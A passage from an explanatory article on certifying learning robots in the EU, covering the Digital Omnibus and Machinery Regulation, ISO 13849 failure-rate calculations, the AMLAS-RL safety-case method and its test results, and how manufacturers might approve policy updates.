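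An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery.

The text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* obliges the European Commission to reintroduce these requirements through corresponding rules in the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so there could be a gap of about 18 months before the AI rules take effect.

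EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, although harmonised standards for AI in machinery do not exist yet. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act once those are available. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also to consider the state of science. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says the Omnibus changes how AI-enabled machinery will be assessed but does not create immediate new obligations for all machinery.

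The Omnibus also lets member states permit real-world tests of such AI systems. A state that does so must first write detailed rules for the tests and notify the Commission. The tests could give manufacturers evidence that a simulator can't provide, but they must still comply with machinery law.

### Performance levels and three million hours

The law does not specify how reliable a protective stop must be. Engineers usually take that figure from ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. It has five performance levels, a to e, each with a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the function from working if someone needed it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

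Level d, common for industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose an engineer tried to demonstrate this by testing alone. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that chance to 5 percent, as for the failure-free trials earlier, gives

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
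|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 30,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 million |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 3 million |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 million |

One robot running day and night would take about 342 years to reach three million hours, and 100 robots would take about three and a half years. AgiBot's six-day run in June supplied about 512 robot-hours, so the company would need almost 6,000 such runs. The tests would also have to keep triggering the safety function, because a stop that nobody triggers could be broken without anyone noticing. If an engineer changed the function, the count of hours would start again.

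Engineers avoid this problem by calculating the failure rate from simple parts whose behaviour they know. Suppose a switch that cuts the motor's power fails dangerously once every 50 years on average, or about 2.3 times per million hours. One switch alone would be in the range for level c. The engineer adds a second switch that can also cut the power, and a daily test that reveals a failure in either one. If they fail independently, both must fail within the same day to disable the stop, which happens at a rate of roughly

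(2.3 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Some causes, such as a power surge, can disable both switches at once. If 2 percent of failures have such a cause, they add about 0.05 failures per million hours, which is nearly the whole total. The total is within the range for level e. The standard also sets conditions for the design and software, so this calculation alone would not be enough to claim the level.

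The same reasoning does not work for a neural network. A switch wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a network fails when it receives an input it handles badly, so two copies of the same network would miss the same hand at the same moment. Two different networks trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs, so an engineer cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

Standards therefore favour simple safety functions, such as a speed monitor or a protective stop, that engineers can assess separately from the rest of the robot. If those functions limit every dangerous movement, nobody has to prove a failure rate for the policy.

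### What the robot standards add

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition states functional-safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition and groups robots into classes, each with its own requirements. It also gives guidance on applications where people and robots share a space, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. A harmless arm can become dangerous when an engineer attaches a knife, so it makes sense that the standard applies to the complete installation as well as the arm.

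Engineers do not need to understand a learned policy to meet these requirements, as long as conventional functions protect people from it. A learned function that detects people needs a different kind of evidence. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still in preparation in 2025, addresses the use of AI in functional safety.

ISO 25785-1, also a draft in 2025, covers robots that must balance actively, such as two-legged machines. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The Munich filter treats a stopped arm as safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid's safety function may have to keep it standing or lower it to the floor, which is harder to certify than a switch that cuts the power.

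### Turning test results into a safety case

A manufacturer has to show that its proofs, test results and measurements together support the planned use. A *safety case* does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim should rest on evidence or smaller claims, so that an assessor can see what is missing.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), gives a method for building such arguments for machine learning. It provides patterns for the argument and a process for collecting evidence during development. The method suits systems that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement learner creates much of its own data by acting, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos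 and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL.

They demonstrate it with a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. The vehicle has to reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight zones that could damage the goods. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

1. **Hazards and scope.** The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings, then looks for hazards. About 20 time steps in the unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. A collision also endangers the people who retrieve the damaged vehicle.
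2. **Requirements for the learner.** The vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and collide in no more than 10 percent of missions. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so these are also the requirements for the policy.
3. **Training environment and test plans.** The simulator must match the real vehicle and cover the situations it will encounter. The developers plan their training and tests, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers may not see.
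4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy for 500 episodes and test it in 1,000 random missions. They record their design choices so that they can trace a problem back to its cause.
5. **Verification.** The other team tests the policy, including in situations where it is likely to fail.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy as part of the complete system and records its failures, with the sequence of actions that led to each one.

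The verification team ran 500 random missions and another 250 that started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 missions to build a Markov model, like the one for the underwater robot, and calculated the same measures from it:

| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
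| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy appeared to meet all three requirements until the team chose a difficult starting position, from which it failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The vehicle never qualified for deployment, so the paper only describes what the final stage would involve.

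### Does the evidence support the claims?

The result is a good reason for targeted tests, but even the passing results are weaker evidence than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of only 59 percent would score 60.2 percent or better in about 23 percent of tests with 1,000 missions. A careful assessor would want a higher score or many more missions before accepting the claim of 60 percent. The drop to 57.6 percent near the obstacle could also be chance, since a vehicle with a true rate of 60 percent would score that low in about a quarter of tests of that size.

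A more basic problem is that the requirement for unsafe zones sets a limit of 20 steps per mission, but the team reported an average. If the vehicle spent no steps in the zones in half of its missions and 31 steps in the others, the average would be 15.5, even though half the missions broke the limit. The team should have reported the share of missions above 20 steps.

Two printed formulas also contradict the text. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle 10 extra points for a collision. The formula for checking whether the vehicle reaches its destination uses the number that stands for a collision. The published results make sense only if the software used the correct versions, so these are probably misprints. In a real safety case, an assessor would have to check the code that ran, because a proof of the wrong statement would not show that the vehicle is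 safe.

The targets also need justification. Imrie and colleagues chose them for an example, and few factories would accept a vehicle that crashes in one mission out of ten. AMLAS-RL assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the wider safety case to justify them, so a well-organised argument could still support an unacceptable level of risk.

Even so, the method makes such weaknesses easier to find. A reader can't tell from a success rate of 60.8 percent alone whether it is good enough. With the requirement, the test plan and the underlying hazard also available, the reader can see that the unsafe-zone average doesn't settle that question.

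### Grading the whole deployment

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where nobody has shown that the robot is trustworthy, to T5, where it remains trustworthy while its operators change it under controlled conditions. A robot's level depends on its task performance, its safety, the dependability of the complete system, how people manage it in use, and the strength of the evidence.

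A performance level applies to one safety function, while a T level applies to a particular robot, task and place. Identical arms in two factories could both have protective stops at performance level d, but one could still merit a higher T level because its factory monitors it and controls its updates.

The proposal reasonably does not assume a single acceptable level of risk for all robots, since a toy and a welding arm can do very different amounts of harm. As a result, a buyer cannot use a T level to work out how often someone might get hurt. The levels are meant for comparing systems and planning research, not for certification, so they complement performance levels but cannot replace them.

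### Which evidence survives an update?

When engineers update a policy, some of the evidence in a safety case becomes outdated. How much depends on whether the evidence concerned the policy or something outside it:

| Evidence | After the policy changes |
|---|---|
| Success rate in trials | Describes the old policy, so engineers must repeat the trials |
| Proof by a neural-network verifier | Applies to the old network, so engineers must run the verifier again |
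| Scenarios saved from earlier failures | Remain useful as tests, but the results are out of date |
| Proof of a filter that works with any policy | Still holds if its assumptions do |
| Braking distances | Still hold if the tool, load and maximum speed stay the same |
| Hazard analysis | Needs another look in case the new behaviour creates a hazard |

With a filter like the Munich one, a robot could update its policy every night and keep the same proof.

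But a new policy can still invalidate such a proof or create hazards outside it. An arm might learn to save time by carrying two metal parts at once. It may need longer to stop with the heavier load, so the braking distances in the proof would be wrong. It might also learn to hold a part with the sharp edge pointing outwards. The arm would still stop before reaching anyone, but a worker could walk into it and be cut. Engineers therefore have to limit load, speed and tools separately, and check whether new behaviour creates hazards that the filter does not cover.

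Frequent updates also limit how much evidence can accumulate about each policy. With 11 working hours a day and a new policy every morning, no policy on the June tablet line would reach the 30 failure-free hours calculated earlier.

### How people could approve updates

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to consider planned software updates and any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour in the original risk assessment. A change the manufacturer did not plan is a *substantial modification* if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and certain new protective measures are needed as a result. Whoever makes such a modification must have the machine's conformity assessed again.

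For example, a manufacturer could plan for customers to retrain an arm on new types of cable within fixed limits on speed, force and space. A factory that instead taught the arm to handle blades might have to add a guard connected to the safety controls, and would then be responsible for a new assessment.

This definition may not cover some risky changes. If an unplanned update makes the arm work closer to people and rely on its existing stop more often, the risk may rise without any need for a new guard. The update might then not count as a substantial modification, even though an engineer should clearly check it.

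Researchers have started to measure how well robots cope with updates. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for whether people can keep a robot under control, as distinct from whether it can do its task. Its measures for updates include how often the robot still works correctly with the new version, whether sequences of skills still run, and how often people have to restore the old version. It also measures how quickly a person can take over and whether the records show who authorised an action.

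The sequences matter because an update can improve one skill and make another fail. Suppose a robot learns to pick up cables 5 centimetres closer to the plug. It may pick them up more reliably, but the next skill may still be set up for the old grip and push the plug in at an angle. Testing the picking skill alone would not reveal this.

A manufacturer could use such measures in an approval process for each new policy:

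1. Train the new policy on a copy of the system, and keep the approved policy running on the factory floor.
2. Check that the update stays within the task, speed, load and space that the risk assessment covers.
3. Run the saved failure scenarios and any proofs again, then test complete sequences of skills.
4. Try the new policy on one robot with people kept clear, before giving it to others.
5. Record who approved it and on what evidence, and keep the old version ready.
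6. Restore the old version if interventions, protective stops or near misses exceed a limit set in advance.

Trying an update on one robot first is especially important for a shared policy like the one AgiBot trained on 16 robots, because a bad update could affect all of them at once. The process would still miss very rare failures, so the robots would need independent safety functions whatever the test results. EmbodiedGovBench is recent, and Qin and colleagues note that the software design behind it has not completed peer review.

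### Do the rules freeze learning?

Manufacturers have good reason to worry that this regulation will stop robots from learning after they are sold. It forbids changes to settings or rules if they "could lead to hazardous situations", and it is hard to prove that a change to a neural network could never create a hazard. The cheapest way to comply may be to switch learning off before delivery. Robots could then no longer adapt to worn grippers or new products, and a policy that no longer learns can become less safe as its surroundings change.

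The cost of outside assessment could also favour large companies. The European Union estimates that about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and it wants notified bodies to consider lower fees for these companies. Lower fees would help, but a small company would still have to prepare the evidence and wait for a decision.

In the preamble to its Machinery Regulation, the European Union notes that machines can now learn new actions and become more autonomous, and that the old directive left gaps. It argues that safety systems that change their own behavior could make harm considerably more likely and more severe because they are opaque and depend on data. People who work beside a robot cannot inspect each update to it, and a factory should not learn only after an accident that its robot was running a policy it had not approved.

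The text is also less restrictive than the complaint suggests. It allows behaviour to evolve if the manufacturer has planned for this and controlled the risks. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may demonstrate safety in another way. A task policy has considerable room to learn under these rules if it operates within fixed and separately certified limits.

The complaint is stronger for learned safety functions. Suppose a people detector misses a worker in a reflective jacket. Engineers would want to retrain it quickly, but an examination certificate covers only the design that the notified body examined. Installing the new version unchecked is risky because it might miss someone the old one detected, but a delay leaves workers exposed to the known fault. The factory can avoid both risks by stopping the robot or fencing it off until the new detector has passed, though this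 would mean losing production.

Manufacturers that expect frequent updates may find it more practical to have their whole quality system approved than to have a single design examined, provided that the notified body also examines how the company tests and releases new versions. The Commission must review the safety requirements and assessment procedures by 20 July 2028. It can change which types of machinery need outside assessment as evidence about their risks improves.
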